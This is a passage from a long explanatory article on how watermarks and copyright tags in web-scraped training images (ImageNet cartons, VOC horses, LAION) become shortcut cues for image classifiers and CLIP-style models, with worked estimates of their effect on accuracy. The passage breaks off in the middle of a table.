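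The texts rank differently on the two gaps. The Japanese text lowered accuracy the least, yet it led to nine more correctly classified cartons. The English word lowered accuracy more than twice as much and led to four more. A carton image probably needs only weak evidence from the text to be classified correctly, for example when a network already rates carton and printer about equally likely. A goldfish looks so unlike a box that only strong evidence would change the prediction to carton. The Carton Gap therefore picks up weak responses to the text, while the IN-W Gap grows large only when the response is strong. This would also explain why a network such as MAE can lose few points overall and still have a Carton Gap of +22.

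These numbers may somewhat exaggerate the difference between ResNet-50 and the other networks. Li and colleagues chose the phrase for ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect on ResNet-50, and they report results for other phrases on that network only. Another network might respond more to a different phrase, in which case ImageNet-W would understate its reliance on watermarks. Still, a difference of 20 points is unlikely to be due to this choice alone.

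### How much of the lost accuracy comes from "carton"?

Accuracy can fall for at least three reasons. The text may cover part of the object or add edges that make it harder to recognise. The network may also count the text as evidence for "carton", or for another class whose training pictures contain Chinese text. Bykov and colleagues found many features in networks that are sensitive to Chinese characters, and suggest that these could explain the average loss on ImageNet-W, in which case the loss would not be due to "carton" alone. The IN-W Gap combines the effects of all these causes.

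A model can lose accuracy on watermarked pictures for reasons that have little to do with cartons. The original CLIP lost 4.4 points of accuracy, or about 2,200 of 50,000 pictures, while its average carton probability rose by 0.01 points. That rise is equivalent to five pictures with a carton probability of 100%. Even if "carton" won each time with a probability of only 10%, it could have won about 50 pictures, so nearly all of CLIP's loss must have another cause.

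For ResNet-50 the carton share is certainly larger, but the published figures don't show how large. Li and colleagues give examples of pictures whose prediction changed to "carton", including an indigo bunting, a tiger shark, a hen and an ostrich, but don't report how many pictures changed in this way. ΔP allows a rough estimate. If "carton" has an average probability of 50% in the pictures where it is the top prediction, and almost none in the others, a rise of 7.56 points means that the prediction changed to "carton" for about 15% of all pictures. If ResNet-50 had previously got 76% of those right, as it does overall, they explain about 11 of the 26.7 lost points. With an average probability of 90% instead of 50%, they would explain about 6 points, and with 30%, about 19.

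Adebayo and colleagues scored how much models relied on planted shortcuts and counted 0.85 or higher as reliance. By this rough estimate, ResNet-50 would score between 0.08 and 0.25 for the carton watermark. The network does use Chinese text as a cue, but it is one of many, and other evidence in the image often outweighs it.

The English, Arabic and alphabet texts lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.5 to 7.8 points and helped it recognize only two to four more cartons, so most of that loss probably comes from covering and disturbing the picture. If the Chinese phrase lowers accuracy by about as much in this way, some 20 points of its 26.6-point drop would come from the network's response to dense characters. This estimate is crude because the texts don't cover the same number of pixels, as Latin letters are narrower than Chinese characters and have fewer strokes.

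The retraining experiment is a better test of the same question. Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50, using both ordinary pictures and pictures with added text. The text was a random number of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, in a random size and position. The retrained network was about as accurate as before on ordinary pictures (76.3%), but its IN-W Gap shrank from −25.4 to −5.8 points.

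The text in ImageNet-W covered the same pixels in both cases, and the fixed layers processed them identically. Enough information reached the retrained last layer for it to recognise most of the objects. At least 20 of the 25.4 points must therefore come from how the original last layer used the features, and at most about 6 from information that the text destroyed. Even those 6 points probably include some remaining reliance on the watermark, because the Carton Gap was still +14.

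The 20 points may not all be due to "carton", or even to shortcuts. The added text may also distort features unrelated to text. A last layer trained on such distortions can learn to allow for them, but an ordinary one can't, so it would make mistakes even without treating the text as evidence for any class. Still, two quite different methods, adding text in other scripts and retraining, both give an estimate of around 6 points for the accuracy ResNet-50 loses because the text covers part of the image.

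Most of the other networks lost no more than that in total. The median loss of 6.5 points is about what ResNet-50 lost with the English word, so a loss of this size doesn't by itself show that a network has learned the watermark. We can't subtract 6 points from every network's loss, though, since a more accurate network may also cope better with a partly covered object. *SwordBench*, which adapts ImageNet-W by writing class names on the pictures in place of the Chinese phrase, reports that such text doesn't lower the accuracy of DINOv2, a mid-sized ViT trained without labels. Text over a picture can thus do almost no harm to some networks, but class names in Latin letters may cover less than the Chinese phrase does, and DINOv2 is not among the 32 networks in Li and colleagues' study.

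The ΔP estimate for MAE falls between those for CLIP and ResNet-50. MAE's carton probability rose by 0.50 percentage points. If the average winning probability is 50%, that amounts to about 500 pictures, compared with a net loss of 2,200. Cartons would then explain at most about a quarter of the loss.

All seven overlays that Li and colleagues tested were writing of some kind, and a control without text would make these estimates less speculative. One could break up the strokes of 捷径捷径捷径 and scatter the pieces over the same band, with the same number of white pixels at the same opacity. If accuracy fell just as far, the characters would not matter. If it fell by only a few points, that drop would be the effect of the covering alone. Counting the pictures whose prediction changes to carton would be even easier, since it only requires saving each network's predictions for the two sets.

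## Do other classes and newer models respond to watermarks?

Researchers have measured the effect of the watermark mostly on "carton", the class where they first noticed it. But sellers who print a factory's name over pictures of boxes probably do the same with other goods, many of which have their own ImageNet classes. In 2023 Bykov and colleagues therefore tested all 1,000 class outputs of 20 ImageNet networks to see which respond to added text.

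### Treating a class output as a watermark detector

They started with a public sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and dropped two that already had Chinese watermarks. They then made four copies of each of the remaining 998 and added seven random symbols to each copy, using Chinese characters on one, Latin letters on another, Hindi characters on the third and digits on the fourth. The characters and letters came from the 20 most common in each script. Because random characters seldom form a meaningful phrase, a network that responds to them must be responding to how the script looks.

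The text could appear anywhere in the picture as long as all of it was visible. At font size 30, seven Chinese characters take up about 210 pixels of the picture's 224-pixel width, so the Chinese text always ran nearly all the way across and only its vertical position varied much.

Eighteen of the networks were convolutional, from the early AlexNet to ResNet-152, and two were vision transformers. The last layer of each network gives a picture 1,000 raw scores, one per class, which the network then converts into probabilities. Bykov and colleagues tested each raw score as a watermark detector and measured its AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a random marked picture scores higher than a random unmarked one. An AUC of 1 means marked pictures always score higher, 0.5 means the score separates the two groups no better than chance, and 0 means marked pictures always score lower.

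Suppose that the "broom" output gives three unmarked pictures scores of 1, 4 and 6, and their marked copies scores of 3, 5 and 8. The marked picture scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. The text raised every score, but the AUC is modest because the pictures differ so much from each other anyway. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and the text raises each of them by δ, then

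AUC = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A rise of one standard deviation gives an AUC of 0.76, and a rise of two gives 0.92.

A high AUC shows that a class output responds to the text, but not that any prediction changes. For example, if the "apron" output normally lies between −2 and 0 and the text raises it by 3, its AUC is 1. But if the correct class has a score of 12, the network still predicts that class. A high AUC is therefore a weaker finding than a rise in wrong predictions of "carton".

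### Which classes responded

Bykov and colleagues averaged each class's AUC over the 20 networks. The highest averages for Chinese text were clearly above those for the other scripts. Besides "carton", the classes that responded to Chinese text included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Those that responded to the other scripts included "web site" and "book jacket", which normally have text on them.

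From this contrast, Bykov and colleagues conclude that detecting Chinese text is Clever Hans behaviour, whereas detecting the other scripts may be legitimate. This is convincing for brooms and aprons but less so for monitors, since screens often show text. The list fits the idea that the marks came from online shops, because wholesalers advertise monitors, brooms, aprons, safes and boxes.

Nearly all the networks had outputs that were sensitive to Chinese text, and GoogLeNet had as many as 285. That number is easy to misread, because Bykov and colleagues counted sensitivity in both directions:

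d = max(AUC, 1 − AUC)

The value of d is 0.95 both for an output that nearly always rises when the text appears (AUC 0.95) and for one that nearly always falls (AUC 0.05). So the 285 outputs probably include many classes that the text makes less likely.

Bykov and colleagues describe the falling outputs as detectors of the absence of Chinese watermarks, and report that the other scripts had no comparable effect. This sounds stranger than it is, because the usual training method makes such outputs almost inevitable. For each training picture, the update to the last-layer weights of class k is proportional to p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability of the class, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both sets of numbers add up to 1, so

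Σ_k (p_k − y_k) = 0

With plain gradient descent, the updates to the 1,000 classes cancel out, so the sum of the 1,000 raw scores hardly depends on the picture. If Chinese text raises some scores, it has to lower others. A class whose score falls may be one of the many with few or no watermarked pictures.

### Does a response prove a cue in the training pictures?

Chinese text could raise the "safe" output even if the training pictures of safes contain no such text. A network may have features that respond both to characters and to the edges of a box, in which case text would raise the score of any box-shaped object. Dense strokes may also look a little like the bristles of a broom. The comparison with other scripts can't rule out either explanation, because Chinese characters are denser than Latin letters or digits.

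Counting the marks in each class would be more direct. Bykov and colleagues show several watermarked training pictures but don't count them by class. The count would have to be careful, because a few pictures could be enough to make the mark a useful cue. Suppose that 13 of a class's 1,300 training pictures (1%) have the watermark, compared with 0.1% of the pictures in other classes. Seeing the mark would then multiply the odds of that class by ten, but someone looking through the pictures quickly could easily miss all 13.

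Some evidence suggests that the marks extend beyond cartons. Bykov and colleagues dropped two pictures from their sample, one of a carton and one of a terrapin, a small turtle. An earlier study with relevance maps had also found a watermark across a picture of a safe. So at least one of the four other classes that Bykov and colleagues name contains the mark, although one picture doesn't show that it is more common there than elsewhere.

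It's much less plausible that each of GoogLeNet's 285 sensitive classes has its own surplus of watermarked pictures. A good test would be to rank all 1,000 classes by their share of watermarked training pictures and compare this with the ranking by AUC. If the two rankings agreed only for a few classes at the top, most of the other responses would have to come from features the classes share.

### Units that detect text

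The 1,000 class scores are weighted sums of the features in the previous layer, so the response to Chinese text should be visible in that layer too. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) looked for single units that detect text. For each unit, they started with random noise rather than a photograph and adjusted the picture step by step until the unit responded as strongly as possible. The resulting picture gives a rough idea of the pattern the unit detects.

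They then compared units by how strongly each one responds to the other's pictures. For units i and j, the method collects four average responses:

r_ij = (response of i to i's pictures, response of j to i's pictures)

r_ji = (response of i to j's pictures, response of j to j's pictures)

The distance between the units depends on the angle between these two vectors:

distance = √(1 − cos(r_ij, r_ji)) / √2

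If each unit responds only to its own pictures, the vectors could be (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the distance is 0.71. If each responds almost as strongly to the other's pictures, with vectors of (10, 8) and (8, 10), the distance is only 0.11. The search used longer vectors containing the responses of every unit in the layer. The researchers expected a text detector to lie far from the units that detect ordinary things, so they examined the most isolated units, usually 1% of the layer.

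In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the pictures generated for one of these outliers looked like Chinese characters. In a test with random characters on 998 pictures, the unit had an AUC of 0.94, and the units closest to it were also sensitive to Chinese text. The researchers then searched a million ImageNet training pictures and found that some of those that activated these units most had Chinese watermarks. This is better evidence of a link to the training data than a response to added text, because the watermarks were already in the training pictures.

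When the researchers gave the generated pictures back to ResNet-18, it often predicted "carton", "swab" (which includes mops), "apron", "monitor" or "broom". Three of the four additional classes in the 2023 study appear here too, even though no one added text to a photograph. The agreement isn't fully independent, because ResNet-18 was also one of the 20 networks in that study. The "broom" and "safe" outputs responded strongly to some of the same ImageNet pictures, which had a watermark in common.

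Two other networks had similar units. In MobileNetV2, four of the 13 outliers had patterns like Chinese characters. In DenseNet-121, one of the ten outliers did, and widening the search to 35 units also turned up one that responds to Latin text. ImageNet has no watermark class, so these units must have developed because text helps the networks recognize some of the existing classes.

### Whether the units survive further training

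The researchers also fine-tuned DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays. The training adjusted all the weights in the network, but both text-detecting units still worked. The AUC of the Latin-text unit fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, and that of the Chinese-text unit also remained high.

The Chinese-text unit is the more interesting of the two because it is probably of no use for the new task. X-rays often have printed letters, such as an L or R to mark the patient's side, so a Latin-text detector may be useful. The Chinese-text detector seems to have survived because nothing in the new training pushed the network to change it. But the researchers tested both units on ImageNet photographs, so the result doesn't show that the marks influence any diagnosis.

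In the 2023 study *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues used a stricter form of reuse: they kept DenseNet-161 fixed and trained only a new last layer for the 256 classes of the Caltech-256 dataset. Some of the new class outputs were sensitive to Chinese text. This sensitivity fell considerably when the researchers left out the 0.5% of features that responded most to such text, about 11 of some 2,200.

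The network in this experiment learned its text features from ImageNet, and the new classes came from Caltech-256. Unless Caltech-256 also contains Chinese watermarks, the experiment shows that a class output can become sensitive to them even if no training image in that class has one.

### Networks trained on captions

The networks so far learned from class labels, at least in their last stage of training. CLIP learns to match pictures with their captions, so text in a picture can be useful to it for a different reason. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues compared CLIP with three other networks in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. All four networks were ResNet-50s and differed only in their training. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn without labels or captions by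 recognising altered copies of the same picture, and the fourth network learned from labels.

Kauffmann and colleagues studied why a network treats two pictures as similar. A network represents each picture x as a list of numbers Φ_k(x), and the similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products Φ_k(x)Φ_k(x′). Their method, BiLRP, applies LRP to each Φ_k for both pictures and multiplies the results, which gives a relevance for every pair of regions, one from each picture.

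Suppose one of these numbers is 3 for the first garbage truck image, with 2 from the tag and 1 from the truck. For the second image it is 2, with 1.5 from the tag and 0.5 from the truck. The product is 6. The two tags contribute 2 × 1.5 = 3, the two trucks contribute 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the two tag-truck pairs contribute the remaining 2.5. Half of the similarity therefore comes from the tags alone.

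CLIP's similarity score for two real pictures of garbage trucks relied on a small text logo in the bottom-left corner, while those of SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. The logo is probably the yellow tag that Anders and colleagues found in the same class, since Kauffmann and colleagues cite their work for the logo.

They then trained a simple classifier on each network's features to tell ImageNet's eight kinds of truck apart, and tested it with and without the logo on every picture:

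| Network | Accuracy, original pictures (%) | Accuracy, logo on every picture (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | −4.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | −0.3 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 0.0 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | −0.6 |

The percentages are consistent with a test on the 400 validation pictures of these classes. If that was the test set, CLIP got 18 fewer pictures right with the logo, and the network trained on labels got two fewer. That network's small drop agrees with the very small effect of the tag on VGG16 that Anders and colleagues found.

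Kauffmann and colleagues attribute CLIP's result to its training, which matches images with captions. Captions often repeat words in the image, such as a company name, so representing text in detail helps the model match them. More generally, they argue that such problems come less from the data than from the way a network learns. The comparison can't fully separate the two, because CLIP was also trained on different images.

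The training method may also explain why the corner mark hardly affected SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Both learn by matching altered copies of the same picture, made partly by cropping. A crop often cuts off a corner, so a corner tag is an unreliable way to match the copies. Text across the centre is more likely to survive cropping, which would fit the large accuracy drop on ImageNet-W for a ResNet-50 trained with MoCo v3, another method that compares altered copies.

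Medical images also have such marks. Kauffmann and colleagues examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. They used its features to train a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays from an older hospital collection with no COVID-19 cases and a newer, more varied one with both positive and negative cases. PubMedCLIP represented pairs of positive X-rays as similar because of printed annotations on both.

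The classifier made no mistakes on the older collection but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative X-rays (40%) from the newer one. With so few X-rays, that rate is quite uncertain. The annotations are only one possible cause, because the two collections may differ in other ways that a classifier could use.

### A class cue or words that the model reads?

Text on a picture can mislead a model in two ways. The model may have learned that a certain kind of mark goes with a class, as ResNet-50 did with Chinese characters and cartons. Or it may read the words and treat them as a description of the picture. The two explanations predict different mistakes:

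| Text added to a picture of a cat | If the model has learned the carton cue | If the model reads the words |
|---|---|---|
| Random Chinese characters | "Carton" becomes more likely | No class becomes much more likely |
| The English word "husky" | Little change | "Husky" becomes more likely |
| The Chinese word for "cardboard box" | "Carton" becomes more likely | "Carton" becomes more likely, if the model reads Chinese |

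The study of 20 networks belongs in the first row, and its results are consistent with the networks having learned the watermark as a cue. The watermark text in ImageNet-W means "shortcut", which is not the name of any class, so reading it would not make a model predict "carton". This may be why the original CLIP's carton probability hardly rose on that test.

Both explanations probably apply to CLIP's response to the garbage-truck logo. Caption training gave CLIP features that represent text in detail, and the classifier then learned from ImageNet's labels that this mark goes with garbage trucks. A caption-trained model can also learn a class cue directly, if many web pictures of watermarked boxes are captioned with the word "carton".

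*SwordBench* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models read the words. Its researchers took ten ImageNet classes and three existing models, and trained a small classifier on the features of each. They then wrote the name of a wrong class over the test pictures. Besides CLIP, they used SigLIP 2, which also learns from captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone:

| Picture | Word on the picture | CLIP: loss of accuracy (points) | SigLIP 2 | DINOv2 |
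|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | husky | 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Goldfish | church | 24 | 12 | 0 |

Each class has only 50 test pictures, so the losses amount to 21 more misclassified cats for CLIP and eight more for SigLIP 2. The researchers chose these picture-word pairs for their large losses, so an average pair would cause smaller ones.

A more serious problem is that the researchers had also written the correct class name on the training pictures, to make the classifiers more sensitive to text. Training on pictures of cats with "cat" written on them encourages a classifier to use the word as a cue. The losses therefore don't show how much CLIP would rely on the words if the class names had not been added to the training pictures.

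The zeros for DINOv2 are informative for the same reason. Its classifier saw the same words in training and could have learned the same cue, but it still recognised the cats and goldfish. Words must be harder to tell apart in DINOv2's features than in those of the caption-trained models, or at least harder to tell apart than the animals. The researchers give a similar explanation, that DINOv2 did not learn to attend to words because its own training never involved text. But the models also differ in training pictures and size, with CLIP the largest of the three, so captions may not be the only reason.

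*SwordBench* also shows that detecting text is different from being misled by it. It looked for a direction in SigLIP 2's features that corresponds to the watermark, removed it, and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. On the goldfish, removing the direction that best separated marked from unmarked pictures recovered only about 31% of the loss. Removing a direction based on the differences between each picture and its marked copy recovered 85%, even though that direction was a poor detector. On the cats, the best detector recovered about 89% and the poor one 96%.

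The same could be true of the units and class outputs in the studies by Bykov and colleagues. A unit with a high AUC detects Chinese text well, but another unit with a lower AUC may affect the prediction more.

The newest model tested in these studies is SigLIP 2, from 2025, and none of the studies tested the chat models that now answer questions about pictures. Chat models can usually read text in a picture, so the wording of a watermark could mislead them. The ImageNet-W pictures would be a simple way to test whether seven random Chinese characters would also make them more likely to call a goldfish a carton.

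## How often do tags and watermarks come in with scraped images?

The horse tags and carton watermarks were already on the photographs when researchers collected them from the web. The people who then checked the pictures were looking for objects, so they had no reason to reject a picture for a line of text in a corner or faint characters over a box. The number of marks in a dataset, and the classes they appear in, therefore depend mainly on where its pictures come from.

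### How Flickr supplied the horse pictures

Everingham and colleagues collected VOC 2007 from the photo-sharing website Flickr in January 2007. They expected personal photographs to be nearly free of bias, because nobody had taken them for research on recognising objects. The previous year's collection included pictures that researchers took for that purpose, and these tended to show large, well-lit objects in the centre.

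A program collected the pictures from Flickr using a list of keywords for each class. The 22 for horses included "foal", "dressage", "steeplechase" and "farrier". The program picked a keyword at random, requested 100,000 matching pictures, downloaded one of them at random and repeated the process with another keyword. After 500,000 downloads, the organisers removed duplicates and near duplicates. Annotators then considered 44,269 randomly chosen pictures and kept fewer than a quarter, discarding those that showed none of the 20 classes or were too hard to label completely.

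None of these steps limited how many pictures one photographer could contribute. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 pictures Flickr found for "dressage" came from a single archive of horse shows (both numbers are invented). Whenever the program used that keyword, it would pick a picture from the archive one time in five. The archive's pictures could also come up under "equestrian", "jump" and "saddle". Removing near duplicates wouldn't help, because that step removed copies of the same photograph that differed in compression or small details, not different photographs with the same copyright line.

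The organisers did notice one bias that arose in a similar way. Flickr listed the newest pictures first, and the program could choose only from the first 100,000 matches for each keyword. In January these included an unusual number of Christmas trees. For VOC 2008, they added a random date to each search. That stops recent uploads from dominating, but a large archive would still supply many pictures.

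### Whose tags are they?

Lapuschkin and colleagues found tags on a fifth of the horse pictures, about 112 of 561, which is only 1.1% of the whole collection. Samek and Müller write that "especially the horse images" often had such marks, so a few pictures in other classes may have had them too.

The tagged pictures seem to come from a horse-themed collection on the web, but their text varies. ViRelAy's *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a guide to software for browsing relevance maps, shows a two-dimensional plot of the Fisher-vector classifier's maps. The bird pictures form one even group, while the horse pictures have several small clusters away from the rest. According to the guide, each of these clusters has its own copyright notice.

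Several different notices could still come from one archive, if it changed its wording over the years or named the event in each picture. They could also come from several photographers who work at horse shows. Reading the text on about 112 pictures would probably settle the question. The source is narrow either way, but if several photographers added the tags, tagging would be a common practice in the trade, and a new collection of horse pictures would be more likely to contain tags too.

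### Search engines and the carton watermark

The ImageNet team gathered its candidate pictures through image search engines, which cover shops and company pages as well as photo-sharing sites. The factory names that Li and colleagues found in the carton watermarks are consistent with this source. A factory that sells boxes online has a reason to photograph every model and put its name on each picture, so a few dozen sellers could supply hundreds of pictures for one class.

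Search language can have a similar effect. A search for the Chinese word for a cardboard box returns mostly Chinese pages, many of them probably sellers' listings. If a collection includes such searches, Chinese text will be common in classes of goods that Chinese sellers advertise, but probably rarer in classes such as glaciers. English searches could also find these pictures, because online marketplaces list Chinese goods for foreign buyers. The apparent Alibaba tag on many carton pictures suggests that some came from such a marketplace.

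Some pictures in other ImageNet classes also appear to come from a single source. Anders and colleagues think one photographer made all the stole pictures with rounded corners. They also report that a "significant number" of the garbage-truck pictures have the same yellow tag at the bottom left.

The number of watermarked cartons is less clear. Li and colleagues write of "many" in the training set, which in a class of about 1,300 could mean 100 or 800. The 50 validation pictures, none of which has the watermark, offer a rough check. If a share s of all the carton pictures had the watermark, and the 50 were a random draw from the same pool, the chance of drawing none would be

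(1 − s)⁵⁰

If 2% of the class's pictures had the watermark, there would be a 36% chance that none of its 50 validation pictures had it. That chance falls to about 5% for a share of 6% and 0.5% for a share of 10%. So either fewer than about 80 of the training pictures have the watermark, or the validation pictures came from somewhat different sources. The second explanation seems more likely, partly because the yellow tag on garbage trucks is also missing from the validation set.

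Some other artefacts do appear in the validation set. For their erasing test, Anders and colleagues removed rounded corners from 10 validation pictures of stoles, a wooden mannequin head from 13 pictures of stoles, and a grey border from 17 pictures of mountain bikes. Each class has 50 validation pictures, so these artefacts appear in at least 20%, 26% and 34% of their class's pictures. The figures for jigsaw puzzles are harder to interpret because the team lists 44 pictures for each of three pasted patterns, and a class of 50 can't contain three separate groups of that size.

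Bykov and colleagues dropped two pictures with Chinese watermarks from their sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. If the sample was random, that suggests about 2,600 of the 1.28 million training pictures have such watermarks, though with only two cases the true number could be between about 300 and 9,000. This estimate leaves out corner tags and text in other scripts. Carton pictures make up only 0.1% of ImageNet, so even a watermark on every one would barely show in an overall count.

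### Watermarks in image search results

For *An End-to-End Solution for Effectively Demoting Watermarked Images in Image Search*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Zhao and Bolin (2019) took 30 image results for each of 200 searches and asked people to label them. About 10% of the 6,000 pictures had a watermark.

That figure may not hold for ImageNet, whose team searched about a decade earlier. It also depends on the searches and on what the judges counted as a watermark. Still, it suggests that anyone building a dataset from search results should expect a good number of marked pictures.

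The same study has better evidence of where the marks come from. Ma and colleagues labelled more than a million other pictures from search results and grouped the training pictures by website. About 4,700 of roughly 272,000 sites had more than five pictures in the set, with watermarks on over 90% of them. Several were picture agencies, such as Getty Images, Alamy and Shutterstock. Others, judging by their names, sold sheepskin or costumes, or published recipes.

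The 4,700 sites are only 1.7% of the total, but the sites had an average of 4.5 pictures each, so most were too small to qualify. The 90% figure probably overstates how thoroughly these sites mark their pictures, because Ma and colleagues had thrown out many unmarked pictures to make the two groups about equal in size. If 10% of the original pictures had a watermark, they must have kept about one in nine of the unmarked ones. A site that marked half its pictures would then appear to mark 90% of them:

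0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/9) = 0.9

Even so, these 4,700 sites mark their pictures far more often than the average site does. Knowing where a picture came from also helped detect watermarks. The best network classified 85.7% of the test pictures correctly from the image alone, and accuracy rose to 87.8% when Ma and colleagues also counted every picture from these sites as watermarked.

### Why the overall share says little

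Whether a mark can become a shortcut depends on how unevenly it is spread over the classes, and you can't tell this from the overall share. If 6% of ImageNet pictures had a watermark, it might be on 6% of the pictures in each class, or on every picture in 60 classes and none in the other 940.

The likelihood ratio measures how unevenly a mark is spread between one class and the rest. It is the share of the class's pictures that have the mark, divided by the share of all other pictures that have it. Seeing the mark multiplies the odds that a picture belongs to the class by this ratio.

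The table compares three marks in the VOC 2007 training pictures, 5.7% of which contain a horse. The 20% share for the tag comes from a count, but the other shares are invented.

| Mark | Share of horse pictures | Share of other pictures | Share of all pictures | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a horse, given the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag from a horse archive | 20% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 200 | 92% |
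| Watermark of a picture agency | 12% | 8% | 8.2% | 1.5 | 8% |
| Watermark spread evenly | 6% | 6% | 6% | 1 | 5.7% |

The tag is the rarest of the three marks but by far the most informative. It would appear on about 57 horse pictures and five others, so a classifier could use it to predict a horse with fairly high confidence. The evenly spread watermark is five times as common, but its presence doesn't change the probability that a picture shows a horse.

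A stock agency sells pictures of nearly everything, so its watermark probably appears in most classes, though more often in those for popular subjects. A shop that sells only sheepskins puts its name only on pictures of sheepskins, so its watermark could be a strong cue for that class in a dataset that includes it.

The mountain-bike border in ImageNet also appears in other classes. Anders and colleagues found similar borders on pictures of espresso makers and guillotines.

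Besides the ratio, the share of the class that has the mark matters, because it limits how many training pictures the mark can help with. A mark on a single horse picture and on nothing else would have an infinite ratio, but a classifier would gain almost nothing by learning it. In the example, the tag helps with a fifth of the horse pictures. A missing tag lowers the chance of a horse only from 5.7% to 4.6%.

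A useful count would give the share of images with tags or watermarks in each class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 images each, so checking them by eye would be a large job.

### Counting marks with a detector

A network that detects watermarks could do the counting, but its mistakes can easily swamp the result. The best image-only detector in the study by Ma and colleagues was right about 86% of the time. Suppose that it is equally accurate on marked and unmarked pictures. If a share p of the collection has a watermark, the share that the detector flags is

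flagged = 0.86p + 0.14(1 − p)

If 10% of the pictures are marked, the detector flags about 21%. If 1% are marked, it flags about 15%, nearly all of them by mistake. Someone who knows the two error rates can work backwards to the true share:

p = (flagged − 0.14) / (0.86 − 0.14)

For 21.2%, this gives (0.212 − 0.14) / 0.72, or 10%. The correction works only if the error rates on the new collection are the same as on the test pictures.

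The count also depends on the threshold, which is how high a detector's probability must be for a picture to count as marked. Suppose a strict threshold catches half of the marked pictures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. A collection in which 10% of the pictures are marked would then appear to have about 5.5%. A strict threshold is also likely to miss faint marks first. The characters in the carton pictures are barely visible, so a detector could overlook many of the pictures that matter most here.

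Errors can also be concentrated in certain classes. Ma and colleagues show several pictures with ordinary text that their detector correctly rated as unmarked. But if some of its remaining mistakes are on book jackets and web sites, which nearly always have text, the results would show clusters of watermarks that don't exist.

Networks trained to classify ImageNet objects are not good watermark detectors without further training. When Ma and colleagues retrained only the last layer of four such networks, the networks were right 64% to 71% of the time, compared with 84% to 86% when the researchers retrained all the layers. They suggest that detecting watermarks takes different features from recognising objects. Many ImageNet networks respond strongly to Chinese characters, but this is compatible with the result because a feature that detects one style of mark can still miss most others.

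People who build datasets can also use a detector to filter out marked pictures. This reduces the number of marks but does not necessarily make them less informative. If 20 of 100 horse pictures have a tag, and a filter removes 80% of tagged pictures and no others, four tagged pictures remain among 84, or 4.8%. The same filter would cut the share among other pictures from 0.1% to 0.02%, so a tag would still be more than 200 times as common in horse pictures as in others. The cue does become less useful in training, because the classifier has fewer tagged pictures to learn from.

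### Watermarked cartons in LAION

Li and colleagues found that carton images in LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, have watermarks much like those in ImageNet. To their knowledge, this was the first real example of a shortcut in the billion-picture datasets that developers use to train large models.

The pictures show that LAION contains watermarked cartons, and Li and colleagues write that it contains many. For the watermark to become a cue, it would also have to be more common on cartons than on other things. That is likely given how sellers advertise cartons, but they advertise other goods the same way.

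LAION has captions but no classes, so the likelihood ratio here is the share of marked pictures among those whose captions mention cartons, divided by the share among all the others. Suppose that 10,000 captions in a collection of two billion mention cartons, and that 10% of their pictures have a Chinese watermark, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The ratio is 100, but the collection has only 1,000 marked pictures of cartons and about two million of other things, so about one marked picture in 2,000 shows a carton.

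Given these numbers, the watermark alone is unlikely to make a model predict "carton", but it could change the prediction for a picture that already looks like one. Results for the CLIP model trained on LAION-400M are consistent with this, since adding the text noticeably raised its carton probability only on carton pictures.

The share of marked pictures among cartons and among other things would probably be about the same in a collection of two billion pictures from the web as in one of 400 million. Li and colleagues also tested a CLIP trained on the two-billion version, and the added watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 16 points, compared with 12 for the CLIP trained on the smaller version. The four-point difference comes from only two pictures, and the two networks also differ in size. The result therefore doesn't show that the larger collection made things worse, but it gives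 no sign that it helped.

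## How much benchmark accuracy do the marks carry?

A classifier can respond strongly to a mark even though its benchmark score hardly depends on it. The score also depends on how many test pictures have the mark and on what other cues the classifier could use. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- the share of test pictures that have the mark
- the erasure loss, which is how far the score falls when someone erases the mark from those pictures and tests the same classifier again
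- the retraining loss, which is how far the score falls when someone trains a new classifier of the same type without the mark

In an invented example, a test set has 100 horse pictures, 20 of them tagged, and a classifier detects 80 of the horses, including all the tagged ones. With the tags erased, it misses 12 of those 20 and detects 68 horses. A new classifier trained without the tags has to learn more about riders, hurdles and the animals themselves, and it detects 76. The share of tagged pictures is 20%, the erasure loss is 12 points and the retraining loss is 4 points.

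The erasure loss measures how much one classifier depends on the tag, while the retraining loss measures how much the tag raised the score that this type of classifier can reach. The retraining loss is usually smaller because a new classifier can partly replace the missing cue with others. It can be negative if the tag kept the first classifier from learning better cues.

### The tagged horses in the VOC test set

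About a fifth of the 274 horse pictures in the VOC 2007 test set have a tag, which is about 55 pictures, or 1.1% of the whole test set. Lapuschkin and colleagues warned in 2016 that when the test pictures share the context of the training pictures, test scores can overstate how well a Fisher-vector classifier generalises. They expected its predictions for horses to get considerably worse without the tag. However, neither that study nor the 2019 one gives a horse AP for the test set with all the tags erased.

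The edited pictures can't fill this gap. They show that removing the tag can push the classifier's score for a horse below zero, but AP depends on how the pictures are ranked, not on whether a score is above zero. If most of the pictures without horses score far below zero, a horse picture that scores just below zero still ranks ahead of them and AP hardly changes.

In an invented example of how much the new rank matters, a list of 100 pictures includes ten of horses, and the two tagged horse pictures rank first and third.

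| Case | Ranks of the ten horses | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Tags in place | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 | 0.90 |
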